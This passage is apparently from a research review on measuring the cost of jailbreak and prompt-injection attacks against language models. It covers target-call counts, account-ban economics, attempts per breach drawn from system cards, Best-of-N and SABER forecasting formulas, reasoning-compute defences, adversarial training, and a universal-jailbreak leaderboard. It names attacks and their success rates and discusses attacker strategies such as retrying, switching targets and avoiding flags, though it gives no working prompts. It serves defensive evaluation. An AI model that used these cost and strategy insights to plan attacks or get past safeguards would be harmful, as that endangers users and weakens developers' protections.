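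The stated length of the judge's input is probably wrong. The judge's instructions cut each request to 1,000 characters and each answer to 1,500, which limits its input to roughly 900 tokens. With a 500-token input, one step on Qwen2.5-0.5B would take about 8.3 TFLOPs for the template attack and 21 for the gradient attack. The table lists 8.2 and 20.0, which would fit if the attacks succeeded on most requests at the first step. But a 500-token input doesn't explain every entry. On the base version of Tulu 3, the gradient attack supposedly reached 50% risk with 59.3 TFLOPs, while the formula gives at least 168 for one round of candidates, regardless of the judge's input length. The large gaps between attacks probably hold, but the figures aren't reliable enough to quote as absolute amounts of compute.

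The calculation also shows that much of the compute counted as attacker effort comes from the evaluator's judge. Even with the shorter input, the judge accounts for about 8 of the 12 TFLOPs in one template step on an 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker who reads the answer personally doesn't need that compute.

The paper's finding about model size has a similar problem. The 7B version of Qwen2.5 has 14 times as many parameters as the 0.5B version, so processing each token takes 14 times as much compute, regardless of how easy the model is to attack. Compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold from the smaller model to the larger under the gradient attack (from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs), but only 2.8-fold under the template attack (from 8.2 to 22.8). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude from this that size protects strongly against gradient attacks and weakly against template attacks.

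With a 500-token judge, one gradient step takes about 21 TFLOPs on the small model and 195 on the large one, a ninefold rise. One template step takes 8.3 and 11.5 TFLOPs. Dividing the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases by these per-step increases leaves a factor of about two in each case, so the larger model took about twice as many steps to reach 50% success under either attack. Most of the contrast between 20-fold and 2.8-fold therefore comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model. Model size still affected the gradient attack more. After ten steps, its success rate was 99% on the small model and 73% on the large one, compared with 99% and 94% for the template attack.

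An attacker who runs the model on their own computer pays more to attack a bigger one. A customer of a closed model pays the listed price per token, which may not depend on the number of parameters, and cannot run the gradient attack, because it requires the weights.

Testing 200 requests took three to ten GPU-hours with the gradient attack and half an hour to an hour with either of the others. If a GPU rents for $1 an hour, that is at most five cents per request. These prices would not deter an attacker, and even a 20-fold difference in compute raises the price only from a fraction of a cent to a few cents per request.

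### Counting calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rejects operations as the main unit for attacks on closed models. They argue that outsiders can only estimate a closed model's operations but can count every call to it. Every attack from outside has to call the target, while only some use a second model or gradients. Developers also restrict access to the target through rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions. Two attacks that use the same number of operations may require very different numbers of calls.

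Their protocol counts each answer the target generates as one call, including refusals, blocked answers and exploratory tries. It counts calls to the attacker's own model separately. He and colleagues ran 11 published attacks with up to 100 target calls per request against five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The table gives average success rates on JailbreakBench for five of the attacks, along with each one's rank among the eight that can keep generating new prompts.

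| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 92.4% (1st) | 97.8% (1st) | 99.4% (1st) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2nd) | 36.4% (2nd) | 45.2% (2nd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 71.6% (4th) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3rd) | 27.2% (4th) | 38.4% (3rd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 78.6% (2nd) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6th) | 24.4% (6th) | 33.4% (6th) | 55.0% (4th) | 77.2% (3rd) |
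| PAIR | 0.8% (8th) | 29.8% (3rd) | 36.8% (4th) | 43.0% (6th) | 54.4% (6th) |

PAIR, the rewriting attack from *Risk Under Pressure*, rises from last place to third within five calls and then falls to sixth. Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the wording, overtakes far more elaborate attacks when given enough calls. AutoDAN-Turbo stays in fourth or fifth place, GPTFuzzer drops from fifth to last, and AutoDAN ranks seventh or eighth.

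The remaining three attacks each use a fixed set of templates and stop when these run out. CodeAttack succeeded on 91.2% of requests with eight templates and CipherChat on 82.4% with five, which would put them second and third overall at both ten and 100 calls. DeepInception succeeded on 31.4% with eight and would come last at 100. An evaluator could therefore make several of these attacks look strong or weak just by choosing where to stop. He et al. checked that the broad patterns hold when the mix of requests changes, but some attacks with adjacent ranks are too close to separate.

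Counting attacker calls separately shows why a single unit can mislead. On the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call per request, but its own model produced an average of 17 rewrites. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only about seven rewrites. ReNeLLM therefore suits an attacker who worries about detection, and PAIR suits one who is short of computing power. The count of 17 is also incomplete, because ReNeLLM runs a filter over its drafts and He et al. don't include those runs.

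They acknowledge that a count of target calls leaves out the number of tokens, the price and the work of writing templates. It also leaves out any search on another model, so it would show zero effort for finding an attack developed entirely on a surrogate. Calls are still the better headline unit for a closed product, because an outsider can verify them and the developer can limit them. Operations are worth adding for any part of the search run on the attacker's own hardware.

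### What one more call buys

Two attackers who make ten calls each may not have the same chance of success. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that a planted instruction would succeed against a small open model 99.6% of the time with ten independent attempts, and 93.6% of the time if the attacker sends the same prompt ten times. The second figure is lower because a prompt that fails once is more likely to fail again.

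The evidence is mixed on whether learning from failures helps an attacker more than retrying alone, though it should. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI models that browse the web on 1,024 tasks with planted instructions. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them up to 64 times, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 started at similar rates, 0.59% and 0.49%, but ended at 95% and 65%, so a single-try rate did not predict which model would better resist revised attacks. However, the comparison is between one try and as many as 64, so some of the increase may come from the extra tries alone.

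In early experiments reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker model that had ten turns and saw which of its previous tries had failed did no better than the same model making ten independent first tries. This may reflect a weak attacker, but it means evaluators should run independent first tries for comparison before attributing an attack's success to learning.

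For the strongest models, adaptive attacks still did much better than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI4I's test of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates worked in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the request after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. An evaluator who tried only templates would have overstated the effort an attacker needs.

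### When a flagged call costs more than an ordinary one

A call that a filter blocks may use no more tokens than any other, but it can draw attention to the account. He et al. count blocked and unblocked calls equally, though their data allow separate counts. They attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 with up to 20 calls for each of 100 requests, using their new attack and a simplified version of it.

| | Full attack | Simplified attack |
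|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 46 | 57 |
| Total calls | 1,580 | 1,198 |
| Share of calls blocked by a filter | 40.4% | 15.1% |
| Calls per success | 34 | 21 |
| Blocked calls per success | 14 | 3 |

By total calls, the full attack costs about 1.6 times as much per success. By blocked calls, it costs more than four times as much. An attacker who has to replace closed accounts would calculate roughly

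cost per success = calls × price per call + flagged calls × chance of losing the account × cost of a new account

Suppose a call costs one cent, each flagged call has a 5% chance of losing the attacker the account, and a new account costs $20. Each flagged call then adds $1 to the expected cost. The full attack costs about $14 per success and the simplified one about $3.40, compared with 34 cents and 21 cents if flags had no consequences. Under these assumptions, the developer's account rules add far more to the cost of an attack than the price of the calls does.

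The 5% is invented. Only the developer knows how often a flag leads to a ban, and the attacker may not know about flags that didn't block anything. A tester whom the developer has exempted from bans never incurs this cost. The tester should still report how many calls the safeguards flagged, so that readers can apply their own estimate of the ban rate.

Some attacks take little effort whether it is measured in calls or dollars. *JevBreak* (2026) reports both for an attack that pushes a model into a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. Across seven systems, the median successful attack took between 17 and 72 calls and cost between 0.2 and 2 cents. The whole campaign cost $32.27. Sixty calls spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic, so limiting the number of calls would do little to stop the attack. A filter that recognized the individual calls could still raise its cost.

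### Reading a system card as a cost curve

Some developers' documents already report attack success rates at more than one number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic's system card for that model gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in one test, and after 1 and 200 in others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success grew with attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) has since proposed measuring the share of scenarios that resist the first k adaptive attempts, and applied this measure to several Gemini models with their external filters off.

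One such curve has three points and covers an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. We can convert these rates into attacker effort by considering 100 targets and an attacker who stops working on each one after the first success.

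| Attempts on each target | Targets breached so far | Attempts per additional breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 21 |
| 2 to 10 | 33.6 | 22 to 30 |
| 11 to 100 | 63 | 114 to 203 |

The ranges arise because the published figures don't show when within each interval the successes came. The number of attempts per breach barely changes over the first ten attempts on each target, then rises at least fourfold because the easy targets have already been breached. An attacker who doesn't care which target is breached should therefore stop early and move on to another. One who needs a particular target may have to make many more attempts, and 37 of the 100 targets remain unbreached even after those.

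Converting these attempts into dollars at the token price would be a mistake, because in a prompt injection the user whose AI agent reads the planted text pays for the model, and the attacker pays only to place the text. The attacker is limited more by how many times they can try before someone notices than by money. If each attempt carried a 1% risk of exposure, an attacker would get through ten attempts unnoticed 90% of the time and through 100 only 37% of the time.

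Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 has a shorter curve, from an attack collection by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

For Opus 5, this is about 250 attempts per breach at the start and at most 313 over all 15 attempts. The number stays nearly flat, so 15 attempts are too few to show where it would start to rise. For Fable 5.1, it is above 1,000, though rounding makes that figure rough.

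The same card reports another test by attempt and by scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes, which are extra detectors for planted instructions. The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 91% to 18%, so a success took 5.5 attempts on average instead of 1.1. This fivefold increase in attacker effort doesn't appear in the scenario success rate, because 200 attempts were enough to succeed against Opus 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without probes.

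In this test, the effort measured for breaking the Fable 5.1 product was in practice the effort needed to break its fallback, an older model called Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's filters passed about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack without probes came from an Opus 4.8 answer. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success.

None of these curves includes the effort of finding the attacks. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks in its collection from competition entries that had worked on several models, and it trained the automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The number of attempts therefore measures only the effort of using attacks that someone else had already developed. That effort also depends on what is in the collection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0%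 for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, taken from the model's system card. The September card, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts.

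## Estimating success at budgets and dates nobody has tested

The prompt-injection curves above for Claude Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1 stop at 100 and 15 attempts per target, but an attacker with a script can make thousands. An evaluator who made 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests would need up to 1.59 million answers, or about $22,000 for one attack on one model at the 1.4 cents per attempt calculated above for Fable 5.2. Evaluators therefore measure success at small budgets, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate success at larger budgets.

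### The power law in Best-of-N sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly altered versions of each harmful request to a model until one produced a harmful answer or 10,000 tries had failed. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and manually reviewed every answer that the automatic judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations. It answered 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000.

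For most models, the success rate after N tries roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two rates give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28 (using natural logarithms). Extrapolating that curve to 90% success gives about 220,000 tries, 22 times the experiment's maximum.

Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the final success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text after 10,000 tries, and 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio after 7,200 tries. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break, which made those models look safer than they were.

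A forecast also covers only the attack that the evaluator measured. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another known technique, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. An evaluator could not have predicted this drop by extending the original curve.

The attack was already cheap in 2024, when a run of 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and reached 50% success. But when Hughes and colleagues reused a prompt that had worked once, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so each further use would take about five tries.

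### Forecasting from 100 tries per request

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, attribute the power law in attack success to differences between requests. Attacks succeed early on easy requests, and the harder ones determine how quickly the success rate rises afterwards.

Their method, SABER, assumes that the requests' chances of success per try follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α / (α + β). For a given average, a small α means that many requests have almost no chance of breaking on any one try. For large N, this gives

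success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The evaluator makes n tries on every request, counts the successes for each, and finds the α and β that best explain the counts. Feng and colleagues usually got better forecasts by starting from the success rate measured at n tries:

success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate after n tries) × (n / N)^α

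SABER was tested with three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using the same 159 HarmBench requests and two judges. The true success rates came from 10,000 tries on each request. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail, was off by 12.04 points. The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

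An evaluator with a fixed number of tries should generally spread them over many requests. In simulations with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α varied least with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests. With real data and about 8,000 tries, the split mattered less. The average error was 2.15 points with 50 tries on each of 159 requests and 2.27 points with 200 tries on each of 40.

### Calculating the budget for 90% success

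The same formula can estimate how many tries an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues define Budget@τ as the number of tries per request at which the success rate reaches τ:

Budget@τ = n × [(1 − success rate after n tries) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

This is a forecast in tries, unlike compute to 50% risk, which Ehghaghi and colleagues read off budgets they had tested.

Two hypothetical models each give harmful help on 10% of single tries. Model X has α = 1 and β = 9, and Model Y has α = 0.3 and β = 2.7.

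| Tries per request | Success on Model X | Success on Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 92% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 92% |

The share of very hard requests, those with less than a one in a thousand chance of success per try, is under 1% on Model X and 18% on Model Y.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 tries per request on Model Y, measures a success rate of 67.7%, and estimates α at 0.3. Then

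Budget@90% = 100 × (0.323 / 0.10)^(1/0.3) ≈ 5,000 tries

The full Beta formula estimates that reaching 90% success takes about 5,100 tries for Model Y and 81 for Model X. So two models with the same single-try success rate can need budgets that differ more than 60-fold.

An attacker who stops at the first success spends much less than the full budget on average. Under these assumptions, the average is about 21 tries per request on Model X and 725 on Model Y. At 1.4 cents a try, that is about 30 cents per request on Model X and $10 on Model Y.

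The result is very sensitive to α. If the evaluator had estimated it at 0.25, the budget would be about 10,900 tries, and at 0.35 it would be about 2,900. (The prose in Feng and colleagues' paper describes a small α as meaning a modest budget. Their formula implies the opposite for any target above the measured rate.)

In their own data, the single-try rate and the budget rank two models differently. Under random changes to the wording and the HarmBench judge, the fitted constants imply a single-try success rate of 5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 15% on GPT-4.1-mini, but a Budget@90% of about 230 tries for the Llama model and 930 for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama looks more robust after one try, but an attacker who wants nearly all the requests answered needs fewer tries against it.

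The figure of 930 is probably too high. Measured success on GPT-4.1-mini was 83% after 200 tries and 93% after 1,000, which puts the real budget nearer 550. SABER's forecast of the success rate at 1,000 tries was only three points off, but near the top of the curve a few points correspond to hundreds of tries. Feng and colleagues directly checked three forecasts of the budget needed for 95% success, each made from 200 tries per request. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. Those are good results, but no forecast exceeded two and a half times the tested budget.

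### Whether the curve levels off or speeds up

SABER's basic formula implies that every request breaks eventually. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports data that do not fit this formula. Some requests broke on nearly every try, and a large share never broke in 100 tries. To extrapolate, the researchers had to add a separate group of requests with no chance of success, an extension that Feng and colleagues also describe. If that group makes up 15% of the requests, no budget can raise success above 85%.

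But a hundred failures are weak evidence that a request belongs in that group. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 100 tries will all fail about 90% of the time, while 10,000 tries will almost always include a success. A test with 100 tries may therefore not show whether Budget@90% is 5,000 or infinite.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fit a curve that levels off. They measured success against FLOPs for four types of attack on several model families and sizes, and fitted a saturating exponential. The usual form of such a curve is

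success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−compute / scale))

where the scale sets how quickly success approaches the ceiling. Wang and colleagues use the fitted curves to compare how efficiently attacks use compute. Attacks that work by rewriting prompts generally got more success per FLOP than attacks based on numerical optimization, and misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. A curve of this kind can summarize the tested range well, but for a forecast the ceiling is the weak point. An attack may level off because it has run out of ideas, and a different attack could still break the remaining requests.

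Success can also accelerate. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied Llama and OLMo models with AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and other datasets. Mistral-7B judged the answers. Without an attack, the share of requests still unbroken after k tries fell as a power law. Under two stronger attacks it also shrank exponentially:

- without an attack: share unbroken ≈ C × k^(−ν)
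- under a strong attack: share unbroken ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here C, ν and μ are fitted constants. The exponential term appears when every request has at least some minimum chance of breaking on each try. If that minimum is 1%, the term barely matters after ten tries, but it cuts the share of requests still unbroken by nearly two-thirds after 100 and by more than 99% after 500. An evaluator who stopped at ten tries would see an ordinary power law and greatly underestimate the attacker's later success.

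The effect depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model. Under attack, results for Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from the power law, while those for a version of GPT-4.5 stayed close to it. Halder and colleagues explain the shape of the curves but don't give an error for forecasts at untested budgets.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the meaning of the exponential. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once all the others have been broken, the curve describes only that request, and any single request's chance of surviving repeated independent tries falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, shorter lists switched to the exponential at smaller budgets, which supports this explanation. An attack that reaches 100% on a benchmark may therefore fail on a harder request that isn't in the benchmark.

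Biroli's own formula assumes that the difficulty of requests roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so extra tries become steadily more effective than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli fitted it to 400 AdvBench requests on two Qwen2.5 models, using up to 100 altered versions of each request, then forecast results for 10,000 versions. The predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta formula.

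This improves accuracy, but forecasting still takes many answers from the model. Biroli collected 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 answers per request, while the run with 10,000 versions needed only one answer to each. The main experiments also added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. The same structure appeared in a separate check that used ordinary changes to the text. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

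The choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of formula. On the same set of answers, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under stricter labeling, attacks never succeeded on as many as 43 of the 400 requests (just over 10%), so Budget@90% would be a censored estimate.

Apart from the saturating exponential, these formulas describe independent tries, so they do not cover attacks that learn from refusals. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows how success grew for such an attack on newer models. The first step produced 247 of the attack's 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step there were few new successes. These counts help estimate the cost of an easy success, but a few steps cannot show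 whether the attack would succeed on the remaining requests after 1,000 steps.

### How the defender's computation moves the curve

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning, and did not train the models against the attacks.

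On tasks with a clear right answer, more reasoning usually made the model much more resistant to attack. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. More attack effort raised the success rate, but at any fixed level of effort, the rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page.

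Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced.

| | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed roughly twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three levels between them were about the same. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. Longer reasoning also makes each attempt more expensive for an attacker who pays by the token. If an attempt went from 1.4 cents to 12 cents, as in the earlier Fable 5.2 example, the model fees per success would rise from about 15 cents to $2.70. The developer would also have to pay for the longer reasoning on every harmless request, or pass the cost on to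 customers.

When another AI system rewrote requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by the target model. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to their grading, because the rewritten requests often asked for information with both harmful and harmless uses, and answering them did not necessarily break OpenAI's policies. That is a reasonable defense of the model, but an attacker who can use the answer for harm may not care whether it broke a policy. A separate attack made the models reason less than usual, which restored much of their vulnerability, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

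A later paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), tested 12 open reasoning models and found that more reasoning improved robustness if attackers could not see or reach the intermediate steps. When the steps were exposed, more reasoning made the models less robust. Bigger models did not solve this. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest models in each family were the most resistant to harmful text inserted into their reasoning. A robustness result for a product that hides its reasoning therefore may not apply to the same model with open weights.

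### Whether training keeps up with attacks

A developer can also use compute before release for adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking the model and adding the attacked examples to its training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared how quickly attackers and defenders benefit from more compute. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most were classifiers, such as spam filters, and an attack succeeded if it made the classifier change a correct answer.

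For each Pythia spam filter, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender had used for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's compute by 1.5, then after ten doublings the defender's compute would have grown about 1,000-fold and the attacker's about 58-fold.

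The comparison favors the attacker less than it seems to, because the defender trains once, while the attacker in these experiments used new compute for every message. In one test on the Pythia spam filters, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute per message succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute cut the success rate to under 10%. The defender therefore used only as much compute in total as the attacker used on ten messages. A reusable attack would remove this advantage, because the attacker would also need to compute it only once.

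Size alone was not a reliable defense. On the spam task, one 50-fold increase in parameters made the undefended classifier easier to attack. But larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That suggestion extrapolates to untested sizes. Adversarial training also did not reliably protect any model when the attacker moved the adversarial text from the end of the message to the beginning. The results apply most directly to the filters around a deployed model, because filters are also classifiers.

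### Why a cost figure needs a date

A measured attack cost becomes outdated even if the model and its safeguards stay the same, because computing gets cheaper and the AI systems that attackers use get better. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If attack costs fell at the same rate, the $14,200 lower bound in the next section would drop to about $1,100 after one year.

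The 13-fold yearly price drop applies to only part of an attacker's costs. It holds for a buyer who can switch to any cheaper model that achieves the same score. An attacker can do that for the model that writes the attacks, but has to query the protected model at whatever price its developer charges. Skilled labor and replacement accounts also don't become 13 times cheaper in a year.

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to find: $3,000 for the attacker's own models, $3,000 for queries to the target, and $4,000 for labor and accounts. If only the cost of the attacker's own models falls 13-fold over a year, the total drops to about $7,200, but if all three costs fall that much, it drops to about $770.

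AI agents can push the total toward the lower figure by taking over human work. The agent-swarm tests on Gemini models, mentioned above, are an early example. Once an agent designs the attacks, part of the labor cost becomes a computing cost, which falls as computing gets cheaper. Better agents may also need fewer tries. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* evaluated more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

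For a model that its developer has stopped updating, attack costs should fall faster than computing prices alone would suggest, because attackers keep improving while the model stays the same. The newest models are also becoming more capable, and their developers may add filters, so the cost of attacking them could rise or fall. Nobody has yet measured an annual rate for attacks that could replace Epoch AI's 13-fold figure.

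The safest way to update a cost figure is to run the test again with current attackers. If that isn't possible, the original report should at least list separately the costs of the attacker's models, queries, labor and accounts, with the date and the version of each model. A later reader can then reprice the computing without assuming that everything else fell in price at the same rate. Repricing cannot account for better attack methods, so a claim that an attack costs "more than $10,000" becomes unreliable sooner than a report that somebody found an attack for $10,000.

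## Pricing one universal jailbreak by automated search

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It ranks four flagship models by how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) includes the formula along with the results, so outsiders can check the prices. The ranking holds up, but by that formula the lower bound for the strongest models, "more than $14,200", appears to be about 13 times too high.

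### The candidates and the three test stages

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the others add to it or disguise it. Together they allow hundreds of millions of valid combinations, each a candidate jailbreak.

The team tested two pools of candidates. It drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 request-carrying blocks. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500, using the blocks that tend to work in practice. All 1,500 are static attacks, which are fixed in advance. The team left dynamic attacks, which the attacker adjusts according to the target's responses, for a later edition.

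The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. As a baseline, the team gave each model every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Simply repeating a request therefore rarely produced harmful help, unlike in the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues.

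Trying every candidate on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues therefore tested in three stages and dropped weak candidates early.

| Stage | Requests in each domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

A candidate that passes the third stage works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, which is FAR.AI's threshold for "universal". The team applied the stages separately to each model and domain, so a candidate could fail a stage in chemistry but continue in cyber.

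The first stage rarely rejects good candidates. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 20% has a 6% chance. The earlier stages had already used 32 of the 72 requests behind the final rate, so it is only partly a test on new requests. But nobody adjusted the candidates between stages, so the overlap probably made little difference.

### What the evaluators missed

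Three automated evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer. The first rated how fully the answer complied, the second whether it addressed the request, and the third how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

To measure the evaluators' errors, five members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand. Reviewers then relabeled the 84 answers on which the team and the evaluators disagreed, without seeing either verdict. By the final labels, the evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of those that were. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured error rates but cannot raise them, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

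Missed jailbreaks affect this test much more than false positives, which hardly matter. At the average error rates, an attack that actually works on 80% of requests would score only about 62% and fail. It would have to work on 98% to score 75%. If false positives occur independently, a useless candidate has only about a one-in-50,000 chance of getting the four it needs to pass the first stage.

In biology, the evaluators missed a third of the jailbroken answers. If they missed that share for every attack, even a perfect attack would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The miss rate must vary, though, because the expert pool produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. Perhaps the evaluators recognize complete answers more easily than partial ones. The threshold is still stricter in practice than it sounds, and the counts of universal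 jailbreaks are probably too low.

Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue that the comparison between models still holds because the error rates were similar. This is reasonable for the two weaker models, since the evaluators missed 24.7% of the jailbroken answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those from Grok 4.3. The team could not measure this rate for the two stronger models, because it found no jailbroken answers among the 200 it checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

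### Universal jailbreaks by model and domain

The table counts each candidate that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), which reports a separate test by a security company, also ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest.

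On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, against 6.3% of the random candidates, a 12-fold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the expert pool was half the size of the random one. An attacker with the expert's list would need only one or two candidates on average to find such a jailbreak.

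The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more effectively. On these two models, the expert's candidates did well in the same domains as the random ones (rank correlation 0.93). Random search can therefore show where a model is weak, but it greatly overstates how much a skilled attacker would have to spend.

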